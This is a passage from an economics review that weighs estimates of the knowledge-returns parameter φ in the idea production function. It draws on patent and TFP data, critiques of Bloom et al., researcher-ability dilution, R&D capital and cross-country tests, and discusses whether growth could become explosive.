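There are several possible reasons for a small θ. New technology may take decades to spread, so the surge in patenting after 1985 may have had little time to affect productivity before 1997. Many useful innovations, such as mass production and the credit card, are hard to patent. Patents may also be a poor measure of knowledge, which would tend to make θ look smaller than it is. Abdih and Joutz doubt this last explanation because they found no stable long-run relationship between TFP and the number of researchers even when they left patents out.

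Porter and Stern also ran regressions with TFP in place of the patent stock, which avoids building the stock from past patents. The exponent on TFP is then φ/θ, because P = TFP^(1/θ). They found 0.13, or 1.10 when they also included each country's capital stock. If θ is 0.1, φ for patents would be between 0.01 and 0.11, far below the values near one in their main regressions. TFP is a noisy measure of ideas, which probably makes these figures too low, but the two methods should agree much better if φ were one.

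### What the conversion means for an explosion

Measuring research output in TFP instead of patents can reverse a conclusion about explosive growth. If a study of patents finds λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the returns to research effort, r, are 0.2/0.1 = 2, which is above the threshold of one for the simplest feedback loop. With θ = 0.1, β for TFP is 1 and r is 0.2, which is below the threshold. In general, r for TFP is θ times r for patents.

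Which figure applies depends on what increases research effort. An r of 2 would make growth explosive if 1 per cent more patents produced 1 per cent more research effort. But more patents do not by themselves pay for researchers or the computers that might replace them. If research effort rises in proportion to productivity, 1 per cent more patents raises research effort by only 0.1 per cent. The exponent on the patent stock is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, which is below one, so growth fades.

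These numbers are close to those in the literature. Sequeira and Neves put the average λ at around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Together with an average φ of 0.8, this gives an r of exactly one for patents, so a slightly higher or lower φ would put research above or below the threshold. At θ = 0.1, r for TFP is 0.1, and small changes in φ matter much less. With β = 0.1 instead of 0.2, r would still be only 0.2.

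With r = 2 for patents, TFP growth would explode if θ were above 0.5. If patents account for all US productivity growth, θ would be about 0.74, since TFP grew by about 1.4 per cent a year and the patent stock by 1.9 per cent. Abdih and Joutz get a much lower θ because their equation attributes about 0.9 percentage points of yearly TFP growth to a separate trend. Whether growth would explode therefore depends more on whether research also affects that trend than on the exact φ for patents.

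The same growth rates make an r of 2 for patents look doubtful. If r were 2, the patent stock would grow twice as fast as research effort on a balanced path. The number of US researchers grew by 4.3 per cent a year, and the patent stock grew less than half as fast. This is not conclusive, because with β = 0.1 it could take more than a century to approach a balanced path.

### Scarcer ideas or scarcer growth?

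If research still produces plenty of patents while productivity growth stays flat, the problem may lie in turning ideas into growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examined separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private-sector firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. The firm-level evidence of Bloom and his co-authors comes from publicly traded companies, whose share of US patents is declining.

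Among the firms with R&D data, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose. Among listed companies the ratio fell, as in earlier research. But when Fort and colleagues counted only breakthrough patents, or counted citations from other firms, the ratio rose for listed companies too. They define a breakthrough as a patent whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

Fort and colleagues also found that when a firm increased its own R&D by 1 per cent, its patents rose by 0.26 per cent at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent at the end. This estimate is closer to a λ for individual firms than to φ, and they caution that it is not causal. Still, it should have fallen if an extra dollar of research had become less useful for producing patents.

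Their evidence on φ comes from the time effects in the same regressions, which measure how average patenting changed over time, after adjusting for each firm's research. In their model, these effects contain the aggregate stock of knowledge raised to the power φ. If fishing out were strong, the time effects should have fallen steadily as knowledge accumulated, but they did so in only 2 of 18 versions of the regression.

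This is evidence against a strongly negative φ for patents, but the time effects also reflect everything else that changed for all firms at once. For example, if patent examiners became more lenient, that could have hidden a real decline in the discovery of ideas.

For the second step, Fort and colleagues compared growth in a firm's patent stock with growth in its sales per worker over five years. The relationship was positive in most periods and did not weaken. They argue that it should have weakened if patents had become less valuable, so the result partly answers the concern about quality. But firms that grow for other reasons may also patent more, so the relationship does not show how much growth the patents caused.

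Growth not explained by firms' own patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. If so, knowledge would still play a part in the decline, but their regressions can't separate this effect from changes in regulation, competition or the wider economy.

The title of Fort and colleagues' paper seems to contradict Bloom and his co-authors more directly than the results do. Fort and colleagues count patents per unit of research, which can rise while percentage growth per unit falls. Suppose 10 units of research add 50 patents to a stock of 1,000, and later 30 units add 180 to a stock of 3,000. Patents per unit rise from 5 to 6, but percentage growth per unit falls from 0.5% to 0.2%. With λ = 1, these figures imply a φ of about 0.17.

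## Does the answer depend on how research effort is counted?

The answer depends heavily on how research effort is counted. When growth is steady, φ equals 1 − λ · g_S/g_A, so any error in the growth rate of research effort produces an error in φ. With λ = 1 and TFP growth of 1.41 per cent a year, lowering the estimated yearly growth of effort by one percentage point raises φ by 0.71. The US estimate of −2.65 assumes that effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year.

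### Spending divided by wages

Bloom and his co-authors divide research spending by graduates' wages and call the result the "effective number of researchers". A laboratory that replaces one researcher earning $200,000 with two earning $100,000 each has not increased its effort by this measure, which is why they argue that the series already corrects for any decline in talent.

Most of the decline in growth per unit of research effort that Bloom et al. find comes from how they measure effort. In the online critique *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) retrace the calculation, in which growth per unit of effort falls by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and 2000 to 2014. Measured effort rose 23-fold over that period. If it had only doubled, the factor would have been 3.6.

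Guzey and colleagues object that researchers' pay varies far less than their talent. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.22 times the average for male graduates. William Shockley, who co-invented the transistor, paid himself just five times as much as the lowest-paid researcher in the laboratory he founded. Suppose ten exceptional people produce all the ideas in a field and then leave for better-paid work elsewhere. If the field replaces them with 1,000 ordinary researchers at a fifth of the salary, its spending and its measured research effort both rise 20-fold.

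But unequal talent at similar pay biases φ only if talent per dollar has fallen over time. If exceptional researchers had always been as common and as underpaid as they are now, the series would have the wrong level but the right growth rate, and only the growth rate enters the formula. Guzey and colleagues suspect talent per dollar has fallen in semiconductors, because software companies now hire many of the people who would once have designed chips, but they admit they have no solid data on this.

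Guzey and colleagues also question which researchers belong in the count. Bloom and his co-authors estimate that the effort needed to double chip density rose 18-fold, counting all research at the main chip companies. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the increase to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining research has nothing to do with density, and that the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas as in the 1970s. Those assumptions would eliminate the increase. They find this outcome implausible and offer it only to show how much the count depends on such assumptions.

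The effect on φ is smaller than these numbers suggest, because chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year. Over 43 years, an 18-fold increase in effort gives a φ of 0.81, an 8-fold increase gives 0.86 and no increase gives 1.

Some agricultural research only prevents losses. Weeds and pests evolve resistance, so researchers have to develop new herbicides and pesticides just to maintain crop yields. If this work has taken up a growing share of agricultural research, effort to raise yields has grown more slowly than total effort, and an estimate of φ based on the total is too low.

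Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021 by asking whether anyone really believed that the quality-adjusted number of researchers working on chip density was the same in 1975 as in 2005. This is a good argument against φ = 1, which would require constant effort, but it does not support any particular lower value. They did not respond to the objection that pay does not reflect talent.

They did respond to the observation that US TFP since 1950 looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve. If so, they wrote, exponential growth is even harder to achieve than they had claimed. The idea production function supports this conclusion. If A rises by the same amount every year while effort keeps growing, λ · g_S + φ · g_A must be zero, so φ = −λ · g_S/g_A. At the average growth rates above, φ is −3.65 when λ = 1, and it is negative for any positive λ.

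Guzey and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that TFP does not measure innovation. TFP fell by about 2 per cent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. If knowledge really grew by 3 per cent a year, the same effort series would give a φ of −0.72.

### Did research draw in less able people?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, provide the evidence on talent that Guzey and colleagues lacked. They also argue that dividing research spending by wages can mismeasure research effort even if pay tracks talent perfectly.

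Suppose a field of 100 researchers, each earning $100,000, expands to 300. The newcomers are less able, so average ability halves and average pay falls to $50,000. Spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. The 300 researchers do as much as 150 of the original ones, so effort has risen by half. But dividing $15 million by the new average wage gives 300, which wrongly implies that effort has tripled. The correct divisor is the price of a fixed amount of ability. That price is still $100,000 for the ability of one original researcher, but it does not appear in any wage statistics.

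Bloom and his co-authors divide by the wages of male graduates in general, which would avoid the problem if the average ability of graduates had stayed the same. Ekerdt and Wu argue that it fell. The number of US researchers rose about six-fold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, but the share of college graduates who worked in research fell. Research therefore expanded because many more people went to college, which lowered the average ability of graduates both inside and outside research.

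Ekerdt and Wu estimate the size of the decline with a model in which people choose whether to go to college and then whether to do research. The distribution of ability in the population stays fixed. They adjust the model to match the share of people in each group, the growing spread of their earnings, and the pay of people who switch between research and other graduate jobs.

We would expect a wider spread of earnings if a group that once contained only the most able people now includes a broader range. Researchers who had recently joined or were about to leave earned about 6 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of research were less able than the average researcher.

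Ekerdt and Wu conclude that researchers' average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. In a later version of the paper (2026), they put the fall at 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021.

A fall of 49 per cent over 57 years is about 1.2 per cent a year. The table applies this annual rate of decline, and faster ones, to the earlier US calculation, with λ = 1.

| Fall in average ability over 57 years | Yearly growth of effort after the correction | φ |
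|---|---|---|
| none | 5.15% | −2.65 |
| 49% | 3.97% | −1.82 |
| 77% | 2.58% | −0.83 |
| 88% | 1.41% | 0 |
| 95% | 0% | 1 |

If half of the measured growth in research effort were dilution, φ would rise from −2.65 to −0.83. For dilution to be that large, researchers' average ability would have to fall much more than Ekerdt and Wu estimate.

Their own calculation, which has researcher numbers growing by about 3.2 per cent a year, starts from a higher φ of −0.8 before any correction for ability. The correction makes long-run growth 1.85 times as fast in their model. Because long-run growth is proportional to 1/β, β must fall from 1.8 to about 1, which puts φ close to zero. The returns to research effort, r, would then be close to one, the threshold for the simplest feedback loop. The correction raises φ by about 0.8 in both calculations, while the choice of data changes it by almost two.

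Ekerdt and Wu report that the estimate of ability responds strongly to the spread of earnings and hardly at all to the pay of switchers. But earnings can spread out for other reasons, for example if employers now reward talent more than they did in 1960. Earnings also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less. The model cannot explain this, because it treats all those workers as equally able. If some of the same causes affected researchers, their ability fell by less than 49 per cent.

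Some other explanations fit the data less well. The spread widened by a similar amount among researchers under 35, which counts against the idea that older researchers earn more from past discoveries while younger ones struggle. Adjusting earnings for gender and race leaves the estimated decline at 52.5 per cent. Immigration makes a larger difference. Between 1970 and 2021 the estimated decline is 37.6 per cent, or 31.7 per cent if all differences between immigrants and people born in the United States reflect ability. Ekerdt and Wu consider that assumption implausible because it would put the average immigrant at the 95th percentile of research ability among the US-born.

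Test scores provide similar evidence. Ekerdt and Wu compare two generations of Americans who took a military aptitude test in their youth, in surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scores were lower and more spread out in the later generation among those who became scientists and engineers, but not among everyone else.

Ekerdt and Wu's patent evidence is harder to interpret. They count the citations to patents from the first ten years of each inventor's career. After adjusting for the year of the patent, inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. They caution that the later inventors may have had less experience, or may have had more to learn before they could contribute. If the later inventors had more to learn, accumulated knowledge caused the decline, so it belongs in φ. Subtracting it from research effort would remove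 part of the effect φ is meant to measure.

Dilution of ability, like crowding, makes effective research effort grow more slowly than the number of researchers. But dilution stops when the share of people who do research levels off, while crowding continues as long as the number of researchers grows. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that separating dilution's temporary effect from φ raises predicted long-run income growth by 0.5 percentage points a year. At that rate, income would double relative to the uncorrected forecast every 138 years.

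### Adding laboratory equipment

Researchers also need computers, instruments and laboratories. Bloom and his co-authors include spending on these in their total, but dividing by wages turns it into an equivalent number of researchers. This treats a dollar of equipment as a perfect substitute for a dollar of labour. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, give equipment its own place in the equation:

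dA/dt = [a · (B_K · K)^((ξ − 1)/ξ) + (1 − a) · (B_R · R)^((ξ − 1)/ξ)]^(ξ/(ξ − 1))

K is R&D capital, the accumulated stock of past research investment after depreciation, and R is research labour. B_K and B_R measure how productive K and R are, and a is the weight on capital. All quantities are relative to their averages over the period.

ξ (xi) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to equipment, laboratories use ξ per cent more equipment per researcher. When ξ is below one, the two are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can achieve.

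Growiec and colleagues measure the flow of ideas by US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and estimate ξ at 0.7 to 0.8. For most of their estimates they set a to one third, because there are no reliable data on capital's share of research income. With ξ = 0.75 and equipment held constant, doubling the number of researchers would raise the flow of ideas by 56 per cent. Ten times as many researchers would produce 3.8 times as many ideas, and an unlimited number would produce at most 27 times as many.

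One study finds that the productivity of research labour rose by about 1.1 per cent a year. The productivity of R&D capital fell until the early 1980s, rose while laboratories adopted computers and the internet, and stopped rising around the financial crisis. Overall research productivity, which combines the two, fluctuates around a constant level. The study concludes that researchers lack the advanced equipment needed to find new ideas, not that the ideas themselves are getting harder to find. If so, investing more in equipment, which the study suggests could include AI algorithms, would do more for growth than hiring more researchers.

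Their equation contains no A^φ, so it does not give φ directly. The two productivity terms include any effect of past knowledge. But their data allow a rough calculation of φ. Patent applications grew by 3.2 per cent a year, patents in force by 2.4, research labour by 2.1 and R&D capital by 3.4.

If we count only labour and set λ to one, applications grew 1.1 percentage points a year faster than effort. Attributing this whole difference to the growing patent stock gives a φ for patents of about 0.46. If we give capital a weight of one third, effort grew 2.5 per cent a year, the difference shrinks to 0.7 points, and φ falls to about 0.28. Counting equipment therefore lowers φ in this calculation, because equipment grew faster than the number of researchers.

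Growiec and colleagues still consider equipment scarce because they measure scarcity after adjusting for productivity. In their preferred estimates, the productivity of R&D capital fell by 1.3 to 1.6 per cent a year on average, although they stress that large swings around this average matter more than the trend. After the adjustment, equipment grew more slowly than labour.

If a discovery takes more equipment than it used to, it is harder to make in the ordinary sense. This counts as fishing out, and belongs in the knowledge-returns parameter φ, if past knowledge is the cause, as when researchers have already made the discoveries that simple instruments allow. The regression cannot distinguish this from other reasons equipment has become less productive.

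The results also change when Growiec and colleagues use TFP growth instead of patents. The elasticity of substitution is then about 0.6, but labour productivity falls by 2.5 per cent a year and capital productivity by about 3.4 per cent. They accept that this agrees with Bloom and his co-authors, and add that the result concerns percentage growth, which could become harder to achieve even if new ideas did not become harder to find. With one third of the weight on capital and TFP growth of 1.41 per cent, these declines imply a β of about 2 and a φ of about −1.

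That estimate of φ is rough, partly because of how growth is measured. The measure is the ratio of each year's TFP to the previous year's, which avoids taking logarithms of negative numbers. A fall in growth from 2 to 1 per cent therefore lowers the measure only from 1.02 to 1.01. Because this measure barely moves, the estimated decline in research productivity mostly reflects the growth of research inputs.

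Their labour series also grew much more slowly than the 5.15 per cent in the earlier US calculation. It covers a later period and includes whole occupations, such as engineers, technicians and health professionals, whether or not their members do research. In Ekerdt and Wu's survey data, fewer than 40 per cent of workers mainly do research in a third of science and engineering occupations. Counting everyone in these occupations may therefore greatly understate growth in the number of researchers.

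### Research spread over more products

Even an accurate count of total effort might be the wrong quantity if, as some defenders of φ = 1 argue, a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. Schumpeterian growth models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, describe growth as a process in which better products replace older ones. The versions that defend φ = 1 also assume that research on one product does little for the others. If M is the number of products and A is their average productivity, then

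(dA/dt)/A = δ · (S/M)^λ · A^(−β)

With steady growth, this gives

φ = 1 − λ · (g_S − g_M)/g_A

where g_M is the growth rate of the number of products. The table uses the same US growth rates as before, with λ = 1.

| Yearly growth in the number of products | Yearly growth of effort per product | φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.15% | −2.65 |
| 1.7% | 3.45% | −1.45 |
| 3.74% | 1.41% | 0 |
| 5.15% | 0% | 1 |

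φ returns to one only if products multiply as fast as research effort. Changing λ does not alter this, because λ multiplies a difference that has to be zero. Between 1948 and 2014 the number of products would have had to rise about 27-fold.

Schumpeterian models often assume that the number of products grows with the population or the workforce. Ekerdt and Wu's figures imply that the US labour force grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1960 and 2017, which corresponds to the second row. Product growth at that rate makes φ less negative but leaves it far below one.

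Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt (2007), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested the two kinds of model on US data. If φ is below one and the number of products doesn't matter, productivity growth should eventually slow when the growth of research effort slows. If φ is one and the number of products grows with the economy, as in the Schumpeterian model, productivity growth should instead depend on the share of the economy's resources that goes into research. Ha and Howitt found that the growth of research effort had slowed since the 1950s without a matching decline in TFP growth, and concluded that the Schumpeterian model fitted better.

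Their evidence is weaker if the economy adjusts as slowly as Jones's calculations suggest it might, because TFP growth could then have stayed steady for decades after research effort began to slow, even with φ well below one.

Peter Kruse-Andersen (2017), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, reached the opposite verdict, also with US data. His model includes both theories as special cases and relates productivity to employment and to research intensity, the share of resources devoted to research. To see how this can separate them, suppose that the number of products is proportional to L^ψ, where L is employment and ψ (psi) is one if products multiply as fast as the workforce. If φ is below one, the balanced-growth condition ties the level of productivity to research effort per product:

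ln(A) = constant + r · ln(S/L) + r · (1 − ψ) · ln(L)

If φ is below one, a permanent rise in the share of workers in research raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. If φ is one, it raises the growth rate permanently, and there is no stable long-run relationship between the research share and the level of productivity. Kruse-Andersen found such a relationship and concluded that the data favoured φ below one.

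Both tests infer the number of products from the size of the economy, so neither can show how far research has spread across them. Kruse-Andersen's data also include more of the recent slowdown in productivity, which is hard to reconcile with φ = 1 when research intensity has not fallen.

Romer has moved away from φ = 1. In a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues, he said that his 1990 model predicted too fast an acceleration as the number of researchers grew, and that Jones was right to look for something to offset it. He mentioned two possibilities, fishing out and the short-run difficulty of expanding research quickly.

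Adjusting research effort for both growth in the number of products and Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of the decline in researchers' average ability makes φ = 1 look less implausible. Their count of researchers rose 2.3-fold relative to the labour force between 1960 and 2017, while average ability fell by 49 per cent. If the number of products grew in proportion to the labour force, effective research per product rose by only about 19 per cent over those 57 years. With TFP growth of 1.41 per cent a year and λ = 1, φ would be about 0.8. If effort is instead taken to have grown by 5.15 per cent a year before the same two adjustments, φ is about −0.6.

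The higher figure holds only if research on one product is of little use to the others and the number of products has grown as fast as the workforce. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity fell within most of the firms they studied, which counts against this explanation. But some of those firms may have widened their own range of products, which sales and employment figures would not show.

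## Do other periods and countries give different values?

Estimates of φ for other periods and countries differ widely, but much of the difference comes from the methods. Short windows of US data give estimates from about −4 to slightly above one. World growth accelerated for thousands of years, but that record is not enough to determine even the sign of φ. Some studies of other countries report values close to one, but their data also fit much lower values.

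### The United States by decade

The US estimates of φ so far describe periods of 40 years or more. The working paper by Bloom and colleagues also compares shorter periods. It gives the fall in research productivity, or percentage growth per unit of research effort, between the averages for particular decades. With λ = 1, the same method as for the full period gives

φ = 1 − (yearly fall in research productivity)/(yearly growth of TFP)

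The values of φ below come from applying the formula to figures from Bloom and his co-authors, who do not calculate φ for separate windows. The calculation counts years from the middle of one period to the middle of the other. Their last period, the 2000s, runs to 2014. TFP has grown by about 1.5 per cent a year on average since the 1930s, but the rate varied between windows, so the table also shows results for 1 and 2 per cent.

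| Window | Fall in research productivity | Yearly fall | φ if TFP grew 1% a year | φ if 1.5% | φ if 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s to 2000s | 41-fold | 5.1% | – | −2.4 | – |
| 1930s to 1960s | 5.1-fold | 5.4% | −4.4 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| 1960s to 1980s | 4.7-fold | 7.7% | −6.7 | −4.2 | −2.9 |
| 1960s to 2000s | 8-fold | 5.0% | −4.0 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| 1980s to 2000s | 1.7-fold | 2.4% | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

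If growth was 1.5 per cent throughout, φ rose from −2.6 in the first three decades to −0.6 in the last two. But the same figures imply that TFP growth was about 44 per cent lower in the 1980s and the 2000s than in the 1930s, so the 2 per cent column probably suits the early decades better and the 1 per cent column the late ones. With those growth rates, φ hardly changed, going from about −1.7 to about −1.4.

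Comparing adjacent decades gives implausible estimates of φ. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the recovery in TFP growth outpaced the rise in research effort, so research productivity increased slightly. Taken literally, this puts φ just above one. Research productivity must then have fallen by a factor of more than 1.7 between the 1990s and the 2000s, which puts φ at −1.9 or lower. Existing knowledge is unlikely to have gone from strongly helping research to strongly hindering it within a decade.

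### Why short windows mislead

An error in the growth rate at either end of a window matters more when the window is short. Bloom and his co-authors take TFP growth for the 1930s and 1940s from the economist Robert Gordon and for later years from official statistics. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer have since produced new estimates for 1899 to 1941. They find slower TFP growth than earlier research and doubt that the 1930s were the century's fastest decade.

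If growth in the 1930s was 25 per cent lower than Bloom and his co-authors assume, φ would rise only from −2.4 to −2.1 over the full period, but from −2.6 to −2.0 over the window from the 1930s to the 1960s. Over a single decade, the same error would move φ by 1.9. A recession that lowers average growth at one end of a window has the same effect on φ as a measurement error of the same size.

Delay causes a different problem, because new ideas take time to affect productivity. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) allows five years for this in its study of semiconductor productivity. If effort grows steadily, the delay matters little, because effort five years ago grew at the same rate as effort today. But if effort rises by half in one decade and productivity growth responds only in the next, research productivity appears to fall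 by a third and then recover. With TFP growth of 1.5 per cent, the estimate of φ would be 2.7 too low in the first decade and 2.7 too high in the second.

Short windows are also a problem for the simpler formula, β = λ · g_S/g_A, which holds only when growth rates are steady. After the growth rate of research effort changes, the gap between actual and balanced productivity growth takes roughly 0.69/(λ · g_S) years to halve. That is 16 years if effort grows by 4.3 per cent a year and λ is one, and 32 years if λ is 0.5. Data from one or two decades may therefore mostly reflect the adjustment rather than balanced growth.

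These problems affect estimates of φ more than some of the choices economists usually argue about. When Bloom and colleagues replace graduates' wages with GDP per person in their measure of research effort, for example, their full-period estimate of φ rises only from −2.1 to −1.6.

### Growth before 1900

Using a much longer record avoids the effects of the business cycle, but it requires population estimates, because nobody measured research or productivity before modern times. In his 2004 chapter, Jones traces the reasoning behind this approach to William Petty, who wrote in 1682 that an ingenious person is more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400.

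*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Michael Kremer, 1993) uses estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In its simplest model, twice as many people have twice as many ideas, and each idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so λ and φ are both one. Better technology feeds more people, and population grows until income per head returns to its old level. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to its size. Kremer found this broadly true for most of history, until growth slowed in recent times.

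However, a growth rate exactly proportional to population does not fit the earliest figures well. There were about 2.5 million people in 8000 BC, 15 million in 3000 BC and 170 million in the year 1. A curve with Kremer's exponent that fits the first two figures reaches infinity around 2000 BC. If the growth rate is instead proportional to population raised to the power 0.4, the curve fits all three figures and reaches infinity around 1860. But it still puts the population above one billion by the year 1000, a level the world did not reach until about 1800.

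Exponents like this 0.4 combine several effects. Suppose that a fixed share of people do research, and let ℓ be land's share of output. Because land is fixed, 1 per cent more people lowers output per head by ℓ per cent, so A has to rise by ℓ per cent to keep them fed. A is therefore proportional to population raised to the power ℓ. Putting this into the idea production function gives

growth rate of population ∝ population^μ, where μ = λ − ℓ · β

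Population data can reveal μ but not λ and β separately. The table shows φ for each combination, assuming land's share is one third.

| λ | φ if μ = 0 (steady growth) | φ if μ = 0.5 | φ if μ = 1 (Kremer's simplest model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Growth accelerates whenever μ is above zero, which with λ = 1 requires only that φ exceed −2. Growth could therefore have accelerated even if earlier discoveries made each new one considerably harder to find, because every discovery also increased the number of people looking.

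In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a curve with random shocks to estimates of gross world product, the world's total economic output, going back to 10,000 BC. He found that the growth rate rose roughly with the square root of output, and his median projection reached infinity in 2047. While income per head stayed nearly constant, output and population rose together, so his result corresponds to a μ of about 0.5. According to the table, φ could then be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, depending on crowding. This correspondence is less exact for the last two centuries of his data, when income per head rose too.

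Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Technology and population later grew faster in the regions that had more people at the time of separation. If all the regions began with similar technology, this is evidence about λ, because it suggests that more people find more ideas. It is little evidence about φ, because comparing regions with the same initial A cannot show the effect of a larger A.

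In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (2001), Charles Jones simulated population and living standards over thousands of years. In his model, too, more people produce more ideas, which allow more population growth. But he found that the most important factor in the transition to modern growth was an increase in the share of output paid to inventors, for instance through better property rights. If he is right, research effort per person also rose. A calculation that assumes a fixed share of researchers would then attribute some of the acceleration to φ or λ when it came from better incentives.

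### Has φ stayed constant?

A single φ can account for both the long acceleration and its end. In rich countries, higher incomes stopped leading to larger families, which broke the link from technology to population. After that, research effort grew for other reasons, and any φ below one is consistent with steady growth. The end of the acceleration is therefore not evidence that ideas suddenly became harder to find around 1900. Estimates for the two long periods since the 1930s are also fairly close, with a φ of −2.6 for the 1930s to 1960s and −2.3 for the 1960s to 2000s at the same rate of TFP growth.

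The sizes are harder to reconcile. μ is positive exactly when r, the returns to research effort, exceeds land's share of output. If land's share is one third, a μ of 0.5 requires an r of at least 0.67, but US data since 1948 give about 0.27. Either research had higher returns in the past, or research effort grew faster than population. The second explanation seems likely, given the invention of writing, the growth of cities and the spread of printing, and it would not require φ to have changed.

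Recent US data contain a similar puzzle. If β was 3.4 throughout and research effort grew by 2.4 per cent a year after the 1980s, TFP growth that began at 1.5 per cent should have slowed to about 1.0 per cent by the 2000s. But average growth was the same in the two periods. Perhaps φ was higher in those decades, or perhaps the information technology boom of the 1990s delayed the slowdown.

Individual fields show clearer reversals. Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity in two categories of cancer research rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. They conclude that ideas may become easier to find before they become harder to find. In pharmaceuticals, the number of new drugs approved per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 it was down by a factor of 5 from 1970. If φ is constant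 and knowledge keeps accumulating, such a reversal requires a change in δ. Since better methods or different approval rules could change δ, the reversals are stronger evidence against the simple equation than against a constant φ.

### Tests in other countries

Like the US studies by Ha and Howitt and by Kruse-Andersen, most studies of other countries test whether φ is one and a growing number of products absorbs the extra researchers, or whether φ is below one.

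Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies that test these theories against each other. Nine favour φ = 1, and only one clearly favours φ below one with no dilution across products. Three support a mixture in which φ is below one and the number of products grows more slowly than the workforce. Three have results that fit none of these theories, and one is evidence against φ below one but does not support the alternative.

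The best-known results supporting φ = 1 come from Jakob Madsen (2008), who studied OECD economies, and from James Ang and Madsen (2011), who studied fast-growing Asian economies including China, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan. Kul Luintel and Mosahid Khan (2009) let the parameters differ between countries and mostly found φ below one. Herzer also made estimates for the United States and for 19 other OECD countries. The table shows the earlier results as he reports them, along with his own results.

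| Study | Sample | Measure of A | φ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen | OECD economies | TFP | No direct estimate, but the pattern fits 1 | Weak evidence of any long-run link between TFP and research effort |
| Ang and Madsen | Asian economies, with data from 1953 | Patents | Very close to 1 | The data do not reject exactly 1 |
| Luintel and Khan | Separate estimates for each country | Patents | Below 1 in almost every country | Varies between countries |
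| Herzer | United States, 1981–2014, 34 observations | TFP | 0.656 | Significantly below 1 |
| Herzer | 19 other OECD countries, 500 observations | TFP | 0.930 | Significantly below 1 |

The patent results share the problem that a stock built from past patents can produce an exponent near one by itself. Herzer adds that the US patent stock grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 2014. If the patent stock measured knowledge well, output per worker should have grown by about 4.3 per cent a year, but it grew by 1.6 per cent.

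He also doubts some of the data used to support φ = 1. Ang and Madsen's study has no research data for China in 24 of the 25 years from 1953 to 1977, or for Singapore and Taiwan before 1971. Filling such gaps by drawing a straight line between known values can hide a real long-run relationship between research effort and productivity and make a φ below one look less plausible than it is.

The statistical tests can mislead too. In the theory with φ = 1, steady productivity growth requires a steady share of workers in research. That share roughly tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993, yet a standard test Herzer ran classified its logarithm as steady when the test accounted for one earlier year, though not when it accounted for four. From 1981 to 2014 the share of researchers rose in all 20 countries he studied, while TFP growth showed no lasting increase in any of them.

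This contrast does not depend on a sensitive statistical test, and Herzer's formal results agree with it. In both the United States and the other countries, TFP and the number of researchers moved together over the long run, while the number of researchers and total employment did not. But when he measured research effort by inflation-adjusted spending, his analysis supported neither theory. He attributes this to the lack of a good price index for research.

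### Why Herzer's φ is so much higher

Herzer's 0.656 for the United States seems to contradict the estimates near −2, although he also uses TFP. The conflict comes from how he turns the equation into a regression. In logarithms, the idea production function is

ln(growth rate of A) = constant + λ · ln(S) − β · ln(A)

Herzer, like much of this literature, uses the growth rate rather than its logarithm as the dependent variable. When growth rises from 1 to 2 per cent, its logarithm rises by 0.69, but the growth rate rises by only 0.01. The coefficient on ln(A) in such a regression is therefore roughly β multiplied by the growth rate.

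He reads his US coefficient of 0.344 as β. If TFP grew by 1 per cent a year, this coefficient would correspond to a β of about 34, and his λ of 0.129 would become about 13, neither of which is believable. The coefficient instead measures how quickly TFP returns to its long-run relationship with the number of researchers after a disturbance. TFP closes about a third of the gap each year, which looks more like recovery from a recession than the slow effect of research.

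The ratio of the two coefficients, r, is still useful because both are off by the same factor. For the US, r is 0.129/0.344, or about 0.37, which gives a φ of about −1.7 at λ = 1, not far from the other US estimates. For the 19 other countries, r is 0.012/0.070, or about 0.17, which gives a φ of about −4.8 at λ = 1. These figures reverse the ranking in the table, where the other countries have a higher φ than the US.

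The same substitution affects Madsen's study. His estimates of λ are mostly below 0.04, but if TFP grows by 2 per cent a year, an estimated coefficient of 0.02 corresponds to a λ of about one. The small estimates therefore do not necessarily mean that extra research achieves almost nothing.

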